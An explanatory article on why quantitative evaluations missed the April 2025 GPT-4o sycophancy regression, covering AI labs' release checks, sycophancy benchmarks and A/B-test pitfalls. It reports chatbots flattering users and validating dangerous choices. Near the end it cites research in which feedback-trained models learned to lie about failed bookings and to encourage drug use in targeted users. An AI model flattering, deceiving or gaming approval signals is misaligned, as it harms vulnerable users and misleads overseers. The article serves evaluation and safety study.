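# Why quantitative evaluations miss behavior regressions that informal testers notice

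## How a model update is checked before release

Companies keep changing their large language models after releasing them to the public. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, within about a year of its release. Anthropic revises both its Claude models and the software people use to access them. Engineers intend each change as an improvement, but some changes make a model or product behave worse than the version it replaces. Such a change is called a *behavior regression*. For example, the new version may flatter its users or lose track of a long task while scoring as well as the old one on mathematics.

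Before releasing a model update, companies look for regressions using fixed test sets, live experiments on users and hands-on trials by experienced staff. In 2025 and 2026, several updates passed the numerical checks but made products worse in ways that people noticed just by using them. OpenAI and Anthropic then published postmortems, which are some of the most detailed public descriptions of how the checks work.

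### What an update changes

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Separate signals may reflect whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Others measure how closely responses follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

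The usual way to combine such signals is a weighted sum, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, explain:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r on the right is one signal's score for a response, and each w is the importance that the developers give to that signal. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier to satisfy than the others, training often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights. Adding the scores together also loses information. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares responses to the same prompt with one another and rescales the differences. Suppose there are two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns neither reward, the other gets the same push from training whether it earns one reward or both. The paper's experiments covered tool use, mathematics and code, not the personality of a chatbot, but they help explain why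 nobody can predict a model's final behavior from the list of signals used to train it.

OpenAI also tries out many small adjustments to training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. Because the combined model is new, it needs its own evaluation.

Behavior can also change without new training. The quickest way to change it is through the *system prompt*, the instructions that the company places before the user's conversation. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began behaving badly after a code update brought outdated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Changes to the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its context, tools and settings, can also affect behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026,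 traces a month of complaints to changes in the harness and system prompt of its coding product, while developers who called the same models directly saw no difference. Server faults can also change behavior, and in August and September 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers although the models themselves had not changed.

### OpenAI's checks in May 2025

OpenAI's list began with *offline evaluations*, in which the company runs a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts before release and scores its responses according to a rule. The sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be.

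*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide Anthropic published in January 2026, names the parts of such a test. A *task* has defined inputs and a success criterion, each attempt at it is a *trial*, and a *grader* scores each trial. The grader can be code, another language model with a rubric, or a person. A faulty grader can lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and ran it in a less restrictive harness.

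OpenAI used the word "blocking" only for its safety evaluations, meaning that a poor result could stop a launch. It considered the other offline scores as evidence when deciding whether to release a model, but did not state a score at which a release would fail.

Internal experts then tested each new model by hand, a step OpenAI informally called *vibe checks*. Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec thoroughly had long, unscripted conversations with the model and judged whether its responses felt helpful and respectful. OpenAI valued these sessions as a way to catch what automated tests and live experiments might miss, but the testers could not block a release. In April 2025, the company launched the GPT-4o update even though some testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

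Safety evaluations could stop a release. They mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model's help in causing direct harm, and OpenAI compared the results with a minimum standard. They also covered answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. OpenAI had begun to measure hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but it used those results mainly to track progress over time, so a model could score somewhat worse on truthfulness and still be released. OpenAI also tested models that might be among the most capable anywhere for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

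*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for ways to make a model cause harm or break its rules. OpenAI used both its own staff and outsiders for it, and it produces a collection of failures rather than a score. The company grouped red-teaming with its safety evaluations and said it had always given such interactive testing weight in final decisions. Human judgment therefore already counted heavily in deciding whether a model was dangerous, more than it did in assessing how the model behaved toward an ordinary user. OpenAI also reserved red-teaming for frontier models and for products that introduced new risks. A personality change in an existing chatbot would not necessarily have met either condition.

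A candidate that reached this stage went into a small *A/B test*, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their behavior or ratings with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The resulting averages also had no formal threshold for blocking a release, but they carried authority because they arrived last and came from real customers. Anthropic notes that A/B tests take days or weeks to produce a reliable result and give little indication of why a number changed unless somebody reads the conversations.

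### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a similar routine for changes to the systems that run its models. The company relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also made spot checks and sent each change to a small "canary" group first. This began a *gradual rollout*, in which a company widens a release only if nothing goes wrong. A canary group works when the fault is obvious or frequent enough to show in a small share of traffic.

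Changes to a harness go through ordinary software engineering checks. One of the faulty changes to Claude Code in 2026 got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and *dogfooding* (employees using their own company's product).

Anthropic compares such layers of checks to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the one before it. This works as long as the holes are in different places. If a company has no offline test for flattery, and its A/B test counts approval from the people being flattered, both checks miss the problem.

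### Three kinds of informal tester

An *informal tester* is anyone who judges a model by using it. Some are experts who do vibe checks on a candidate before launch and know what they are supposed to judge. Others are employees who use the model in their own work, sometimes before its public release and sometimes after. Users are far more numerous, and they use the model after release for far more varied purposes.

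Only the experts and employees with early access to the new version can give a warning before release. Expert testers raised doubts about the April 2025 GPT-4o update before it launched. When server faults affected Claude later that year, users were the first to complain, and Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

When Claude Code got worse in 2026, Anthropic's employees were of little help in catching the decline, because their own use did not at first reproduce the problems customers described. Anthropic later committed to having more of its staff use the exact public build instead of the version it uses to test new features. Employees who use a different version are less likely to notice problems in the one customers have. OpenAI's staff did better with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), employees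 noticed that the model used goblin metaphors oddly often as soon as they began testing it in Codex, the company's coding product, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit. However, users had already complained months earlier about the odd manner of a previous model, GPT-5.1.

User reports are sparse, come only from people who chose to write in, overrepresent severe problems, and rarely explain what failed. But they reveal problems that nobody at the company had anticipated.

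### Three ways to miss a regression

A regression is a decline from an earlier version, so a good score does not rule one out. Anthropic separates tests of what a system can do at its best, which should start with low pass rates, from regression tests, which check whether it still handles everything it used to and should pass nearly all the time. Even a company that runs both kinds of test can miss a decline, and the right fix depends on how it was missed.

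Evaluations can miss a regression because no test covers the behavior that got worse. When OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update, it had no deployment evaluation for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Other developers can have the same problem, since somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it.

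One newer method reduces this dependence. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent real conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the candidate write a new one. Reviewers and automated tools can then look for unwanted behavior in ordinary use and estimate how common it will be. OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking and tested the method retrospectively on earlier releases. Across these releases, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15. The method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a reviewer or tool must still recognize the bad answers.

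Even when a relevant test exists, its score can vary so much by chance that it hides a real decline. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the models to always pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) did not eliminate the variation. In one pair of runs, the text was the same for 93 tokens, then one run planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run failed the task and the second solved it.

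Repetition helps, at a cost. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For comparing two versions, the standard formula gives the number of runs each version needs:

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run and δ is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With the median σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 points, detecting a change of 2 points takes about 9 runs per version, and detecting a change of 1 point takes 36. On a 500-task benchmark, 36 runs are 18,000 attempts for each version. A fault that affects one task in a hundred lowers the average by at most 1 point, so a single run is unlikely to reveal it.

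The formula covers only chance variation under fixed conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, reports that the same model with the same harness and tasks scored 6 points higher on test machines with no cap on computing resources than on machines with strict limits. It recommends distrusting leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups are documented and matched. This kind of miss overlaps with the first, because a test set with three relevant prompts among thousands hardly measures the behavior at all.

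**Measured and judged acceptable.** Sometimes a company measures a regression and decides it is acceptable. Anthropic's internal tests showed that lowering Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers, led to "slightly lower intelligence" but much shorter waits. Anthropic made the change, then reversed it about a month later after users objected. After GPT-5.1 was released, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" was 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers than before, but did not consider the level especially alarming. More runs or a larger test set would not have changed either decision, because both companies had the measurements but misjudged how much the changes would matter to users.

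## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it because the quantitative results looked good, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The three accounts agree on the order of events but differ on how clearly the testers had understood the problem.

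### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and made little effort to explain it, though chief executive Sam Altman posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost immediately. Some of the flattery was merely silly. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* that one user begged the chatbot to stop after it replied "you just said something deep as hell without flinching". Another user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it "has potential".

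Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". After an hour of conversation with a different user, by that person's account, ChatGPT was insisting that they were a messenger from God. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a third user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

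At least two of these users were baiting the model, so the examples do not show how often it behaved this way in ordinary conversations. They suggest that anyone who suspected the fault could easily reproduce it. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides praising users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the old and new wording. OpenAI had previously instructed the model to "match the user's vibe" and now instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem, although the rewording had suggested that it did and an OpenAI model designer had blamed the launch prompt for unintended effects.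 Other observers told Willison that the phrase had been in the prompt since long before the update.

The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic, but going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Because GG was already too flattering, a test that only compared the April update with it would have understated the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died.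 The April update was live for only a few days and is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

### How training produced the flattery

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that combining them may have made the model sycophantic.

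One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but a made-up example shows how a new signal can weaken an old one that nobody has touched. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan, and the model can write either a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. The user-feedback signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the weights of the two signals are w₁ and w₂, the candid answer has the higher total only when

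0.8w₁ + 0.4w₂ > 0.6w₁ + 0.9w₂, which simplifies to w₂ < 0.4w₁.

If user feedback has a third of the primary signal's weight, training still favors candor. If it has half, training favors flattery.

Similar arithmetic shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.2 points higher than the flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.08 points toward the flattering answer. The candid answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three, the flattering answer scores 0.04 points higher. The effects of real training changes don't add up this simply.

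In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who writes about language model training from outside OpenAI, inferred that the company had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has preferred one to the other, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. Lambert suspected that this signal was too easy to over-optimize, meaning that the model could learn to earn high scores without giving better answers. He added that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". The experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which training often favored the easier objective, support a milder version of this claim.

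Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This is hard to test before release because, as Lambert points out, testers would have to invent users with different histories, and no set of invented users could cover the range of real ones.

The Times gives a simpler explanation, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components after the rollback and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal alone.

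### What the checks showed

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. None of that work was yet part of the release process, so the people deciding whether to release the update had no score that measured sycophancy.

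Some expert testers were mainly concerned that the model's tone and style had changed, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model, citing the positive signals from users. A week later, it wrote that "this was the wrong call" and that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important".

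Lambert estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and he sympathizes with the decision. Researchers and engineers learn to trust measurements over gut feeling, and having so many measurements makes it easy to assume that they cover everything. But a large number of good scores did not resolve the testers' concern, because a good result in mathematics, for example, is not evidence about flattery. The A/B test was relevant, but it measured whether users liked the answers, and people can like being flattered.

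It is harder to say how seriously OpenAI should have taken the testers at the time. Lambert notes that models often seem odd, and that a tester can easily wonder whether the oddness is imaginary. OpenAI did not disclose how often its testers had thought earlier updates felt off, or how many of those updates had turned out fine. Overruling the testers again would have been a more reasonable mistake if they had raised similar doubts about every release.

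### What the testers knew

According to the Times investigation, OpenAI engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. The version OpenAI chose, which employees came to call HH, stood out in A/B tests of those candidates. Four employees told the Times that users liked HH's answers best and that more of them returned to the chatbot every day.

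HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a vibe check. A team member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. According to the article, HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in "over-the-top language". Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters write that the company nonetheless gave performance metrics more weight than the team's impressions.

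This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its postmortem that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". If the team responsible for the vibe check was already discussing sycophancy by name, its warning was much more specific than a feeling that something was off.

Retellings have exaggerated the conflict between OpenAI's account and the Times article. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the vibe check had found HH "sycophantic" and that the team had warned against releasing it. In the Times article, the team member reports that HH "felt off", which is close to OpenAI's own wording. The article mentions the Slack channel before it describes the launch decision, but it does not date the channel or say whether the people who approved the launch had read it. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy among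 themselves but mentioned only tone and style in their formal feedback, although OpenAI's account would then leave out something important.

Each account has a weakness. OpenAI wrote its postmortem within a week of the rollback and had access to the testers' reports, but it had an interest in describing a gap in its process instead of a warning it had ignored. The Times relied on employees, some of them anonymous, whose recollections were published seven months after the launch. By then everyone knew what had been wrong with HH, so the employees could easily have remembered a vague unease as a precise objection.

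Dated messages from the Slack channel could settle the matter. Tom's Hardware reported that in June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for information on several subjects, including model sycophancy.

People also disagree about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI's postmortem lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure, but explains the April decision only by saying that users liked the model. According to the Times, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by then. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement, and cite its models' sycophancy as evidence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Lambert, however, had argued in May 2025 that the launch was a simple error in training and evaluation,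 and that people who train models' behavior at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention at all.

Lambert and the Times could both be right, Lambert about the people training the model and the Times about the people choosing between finished versions. A company that releases whichever of many candidates brings the most people back will tend to select flattery whenever flattery brings people back, even if nobody intended to make the model flattering.

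### Could OpenAI have measured the fault?

OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two sets of such tests that anyone could download. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI definitely should have had tests for sycophancy, and asked what they would have shown.

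Sycophancy tests might have shown less than critics assumed. In the 2022 test, the user states some opinions, and the score is the share of responses that agree with the user. Some models agreed more than 90% of the time, according to a summary in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026). In SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous and colleagues published in early 2025, the tester disputes a model's answer and a judge checks whether the model changes it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes two kinds of change. A change from a correct answer to an incorrect one is "regressive" sycophancy, while the reverse is "progressive" and not clearly an error. Models in the SycEval study changed their answers 58.2% of the time overall, a figure that combines both kinds.

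Both tests measure agreement with something the user has stated. Many of the worst replies in April 2025 were responses to a plan, a feeling or a request for encouragement, where there was no factual answer to abandon. SycEval could even have been falsely reassuring, because it ranked GPT-4o as the least sycophantic model in the study.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) addressed this gap with a benchmark called ELEPHANT. The paper cited the GPT-4o rollback as an example of sycophancy that could go unnoticed until after release. It based its definition of social sycophancy on the sociological idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by approving of things it should question or by avoiding criticism that the user needs.

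The first part of ELEPHANT consists of 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, labels each response for four behaviors, and ELEPHANT compares how often the models and the human advisers show each one. On 750 examples that three people also labeled, the judge agreed with the majority more than 83% of the time on every measure.

On average, the eight models gave emotional validation in 76% of responses, compared with 22% for humans. They used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. In 53% of responses, compared with 17% for humans, they suggested only ways of coping or thinking, not steps to change the situation. GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic models, and its 98% rate of indirect language was the highest. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic, although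 SycEval had ranked it as more sycophantic than GPT-4o.

For the second part, the researchers used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In half the posts, the top-voted comment blamed the writer. When GPT-4o had to answer with only a verdict, it cleared 52% of the writers whom Reddit blamed. Gemini cleared only 18%, but it also blamed 47% of the writers whom Reddit cleared, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. Gemini's low sycophancy score therefore came partly from blaming people more often in general, so training a model to lower this score could simply make it harsher.

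Cheng and colleagues accessed GPT-4o through its API, the interface developers use to call a model from their own software. Their results describe GPT-4o in general and do not show how much worse HH was than GG. OpenAI could have compared the two before the launch by giving both the same realistic prompts and counting the flattering answers.

OpenAI was testing for sycophancy by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a sycophantic response. In the system card, its safety report on the model, OpenAI gave the latest GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. It also measured sycophancy in real conversations during early A/B tests, and found it 69% less common among free users of GPT-5 and 75% less common among paying users. An A/B test can therefore reveal sycophancy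 if the company counts sycophantic answers as well as measuring users' approval.

### How later models score

Newer models have improved more clearly on some kinds of sycophancy than on others. Klem and Peters cite an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which a language model played the user in 20-turn conversations. A judge rated the strength of any overt praise or sycophancy on a scale up to 3. Through the API, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 and GPT-5 averaged 0.77. In ChatGPT, the averages were 1.66 and 0.78.

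In their own study, published in November 2026, Klem and Peters ran an adapted version of ELEPHANT on four models, both through the API and in the chat products that most people use. They tested for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. For a fourth measure, moral sycophancy, they presented 1,000 other conflicts twice each, once from each side. They counted a model's answers as sycophantic if it told both people they were not at fault. This measure is harder to dispute than the others because the two verdicts contradict each other whoever was right.

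The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four measures, as Klem and Peters report it.

| Model | Through the API | In the chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of this may be ordinary tact, since softening a criticism can be right. The percentages are also not comparable with those from 2025, because the prompts and measures are mixed differently. The differences between the API and chat product columns are more informative. ChatGPT accepted the user's framing 29.9 percentage points more often in the chat product than through the API, and its moral sycophancy was 24.2 points higher. DeepSeek's moral sycophancy was lower in the chat product (43.0%) than through the API (82.3%). Klem and Peters could not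 determine which product feature caused these differences. Still, a company that tests the bare model for sycophancy could get a very different result from what its customers experience.

The choice of test also matters. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used scenarios about conflicts at work and in personal life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, GPT-5.4 was in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three highest. But when Klem and Peters tested chat products, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash was less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

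## Why an A/B test can favor a worse model

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in its A/B tests, but OpenAI later wrote that those tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how sycophantic the model was. Even a well-run A/B test can favor the worse of two models, because it measures only how much a change moves the average of a chosen metric over a short period.

### What the test estimates

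Let Y be whatever the company records for each user, such as the share of answers the user approves of. If group A keeps the old model and group B gets the new one, the estimated effect of the new model is the difference between the two averages:

Δ = (sum of Y in group B) / n_B − (sum of Y in group A) / n_A

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of users in the groups. Users are assigned to models at random, so the groups should be alike in age, mood, reasons for using the product and everything else that might affect Y. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the new model caused it. Comparing this month's ratings with last month's can't establish this, because a school holiday could produce the same change.

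*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta applied this method to the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave the new model 10% of traffic and the current model another 10%, then compared them after a week. The metrics included engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among users who had engaged at least once. The best results were gains of 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. A model that drove away occasional users would raise depth, but it would also lower breadth, which Meta reported too.

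Neither metric shows whether the conversations helped the users. A one-week test also misses any effects that appear later, and an average hides how the effect varies between users.

An invented example shows how much an average can conceal. Suppose users approve of 70% of the old model's answers. The new model is more flattering, and 95% of users now approve of 74% of its answers. It seriously misleads the other 5%, perhaps by encouraging them to stop taking a medication. If those users notice and their approval drops to 30%, overall approval is

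0.95 × 74% + 0.05 × 30% = 71.8%.

The main result is a 1.8-point gain in overall approval. Even if the misled users had disliked every answer, overall approval would still have risen slightly, to 70.3%.

The people the model harms may well not notice, at least during the test. If they enjoy the encouragement and approve of 80% of the answers, their ratings raise the overall approval rate to 74.3% and make the model look better. In a group of 100 users who each rate one answer, the company gains about four thumbs-up and misleads five people. Five percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been about 25 million people.

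The company can't examine the 5% separately because it doesn't know who they are. Each user gets only one of the two models, so nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with the other. Analysts can compare averages for groups they can define, such as new users or teenagers, but they can't tell from their data which people this model will mislead.

### When worse results raise the numbers

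*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known example of misleading metrics, an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again when they could not find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results. Bing's executives were using query share and revenue to judge the company's long-term progress.

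To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling or less when they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

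Message counts in a chatbot are as ambiguous as queries per session, because a conversation may run long when the user is absorbed or when the first few answers were wrong. Return visits were a natural substitute for Bing, but they help with chatbots only if people stay away from a model that serves them badly. Searchers usually know when their results are bad, but someone who gets bad advice along with a compliment may not realize it and may keep coming back.

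### How much people like sycophantic answers

Early evidence came from data used to teach models what people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two answers. All else being equal, people favored the answer that matched the user's beliefs. The researchers found this by using 23 features of each pair to predict which answer people chose. The predictions were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, about as accurate as those of a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

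*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the ELEPHANT researchers, tested how sycophantic advice affects the person receiving it. Its three experiments involved 2,405 people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

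After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other model, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where participants rated themselves 43% and 62% more in the right and were 21% and 28% less willing to make repairs. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use the model again. An A/B test that counted ratings and return visits would have favored the sycophantic model.

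However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in the preprint that they told the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the preference may therefore have been a dislike of being scolded.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, without labels and in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This choice resembles the side-by-side preferences that OpenAI collects in its A/B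 tests.

The same researchers ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with an assigned model in 12 sessions. Users of the sycophantic model consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral model did, and felt better afterward. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions over the three weeks, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral model.

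That difference is small and comes from a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory. They found no change in how much time people spent with others, and they had deliberately chosen topics where uncritical validation could do harm. The result still matters for A/B tests because a chatbot's logs don't record how users get along with their friends. A company that extended its test from one week to three would have collected more evidence that people found the model helpful, but no evidence of any harm to their friendships.

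Accuracy can drop in a similar way. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warmer gave incorrect answers more often than the originals, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and 11 points on prompts that included the user's belief.

### When the metric is also the reward

OpenAI's A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the April update had also used as a reward signal. This made the A/B result much weaker evidence than it appeared.

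Suppose a user's approval T is the sum of two parts, Q for the quality of the answer and F for everything else that pleases people, such as praise or agreement:

T = Q + F

If engineers change a model without using ratings, a rise in approval (T) is a reasonable sign that quality (Q) has risen. If they train the model to increase T, the rise may have come from quality or flattery. Quality could fall by 2 points while flattery adds 5, and approval would still rise by 3. The A/B test would then show that training raised approval, but not whether the answers got better.

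Other online products have the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) gives an example from a workshop of experts on online experiments. A company might find that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict much about activity on day 60.

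An A/B test can still catch some failures of this training. Meta used a reward model, trained mainly on the preferences of paid annotators, to improve its chatbot characters. By the reward model's scores, version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, above the usual 50 to 65%, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. In the live A/B test, engagement breadth barely moved and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and Meta began treating win rates above 65% as a warning. The test caught the problem because users' behavior no longer matched the reward model's predictions, but it could not have caught a model that pleased users while harming them.

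Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created models of that kind by repeatedly training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users reacted badly when told, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users treated the model as a therapist and discussed things like drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging the habit. When only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

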